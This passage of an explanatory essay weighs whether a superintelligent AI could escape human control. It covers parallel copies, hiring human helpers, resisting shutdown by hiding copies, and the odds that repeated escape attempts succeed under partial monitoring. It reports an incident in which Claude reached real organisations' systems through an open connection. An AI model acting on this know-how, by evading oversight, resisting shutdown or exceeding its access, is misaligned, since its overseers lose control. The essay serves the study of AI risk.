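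Copies of an AI help most when they can work at the same time. If each of Edison's tests took a day, one workshop would need more than four years to finish them, while 100 workshops would need 16 days. But 100 laboratories can't find out within a month whether a drug causes side effects after ten years. The copies would also need computers to run on and workshops.

A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives the example of mRNA vaccines. People can design one in two days, but testing, manufacturing and approving it may take a year or more. A system that didn't care about people's safety could skip approval and many of the tests, but it would still have to manufacture its design and find out whether it worked.

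People could do some of this work for it. Lee seems too optimistic in thinking that people won't want to help an AI unless they understand what it is asking them to do and why. Employees often work on one part of a project without knowing what the whole is for, and suppliers rarely ask paying customers to explain their orders. An AI with money could hire people in the same way. Others might help because they admired it or because it was making them rich.

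Companies also give AI systems access to outside resources because it is useful. In the pinball discussion, one reader compared humanity's advantages to extra stones at the start of a game of Go, which can let an average player beat a much stronger one. Another replied that people who don't worry about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can. If people connect an AI to bank accounts, laboratories and factories, it doesn't have to overcome the limits it would face without them.

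### Unlimited power and enough power

Chaos, slow experiments and scattered knowledge are good reasons to reject the idea that a superintelligence could do anything it liked, but much weaker reasons to think that people could keep it under control. Escaping control takes far less than unlimited power, since an AI doesn't need to beat physics and, as a reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* put it, "just needs to beat humans".

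Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares our position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. People gained this power over gorillas without being able to forecast next month's weather. Bostrom adds that we have one advantage because we move first.

The amount of power an AI would need depends on the task. To dominate the world, it might need weapons and factories, so the limits on experiments and manufacturing could delay it for years. To keep running after people tried to switch it off, it would need less, perhaps only copies on computers they couldn't find. Getting out of a test can take even less. In 2026, Claude reached real organisations' systems through an internet connection that should not have been open.

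How much power an AI would need to escape human control also depends on the people and safeguards it has to get past. If one safeguard has a weakness, the AI could get through without being able to defeat every possible safeguard. But a large enough disadvantage can outweigh greater ability, as when an amateur beats a far stronger chess engine that starts with too few pieces. People can raise the power an AI would need by restricting its access, and its dependence on materials and helpers gives people more chances to notice what it is doing.

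A system that can keep trying may escape even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. If nobody notices the failures, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Suppose instead that people notice half of the failed attempts and permanently shut the system down the first time they do. Its chance of ever escaping falls to about 2%, although it is just as capable as before. But noticing an attempt helps only if people then act, and OpenAI let its test continue after the alarm in June 2026.
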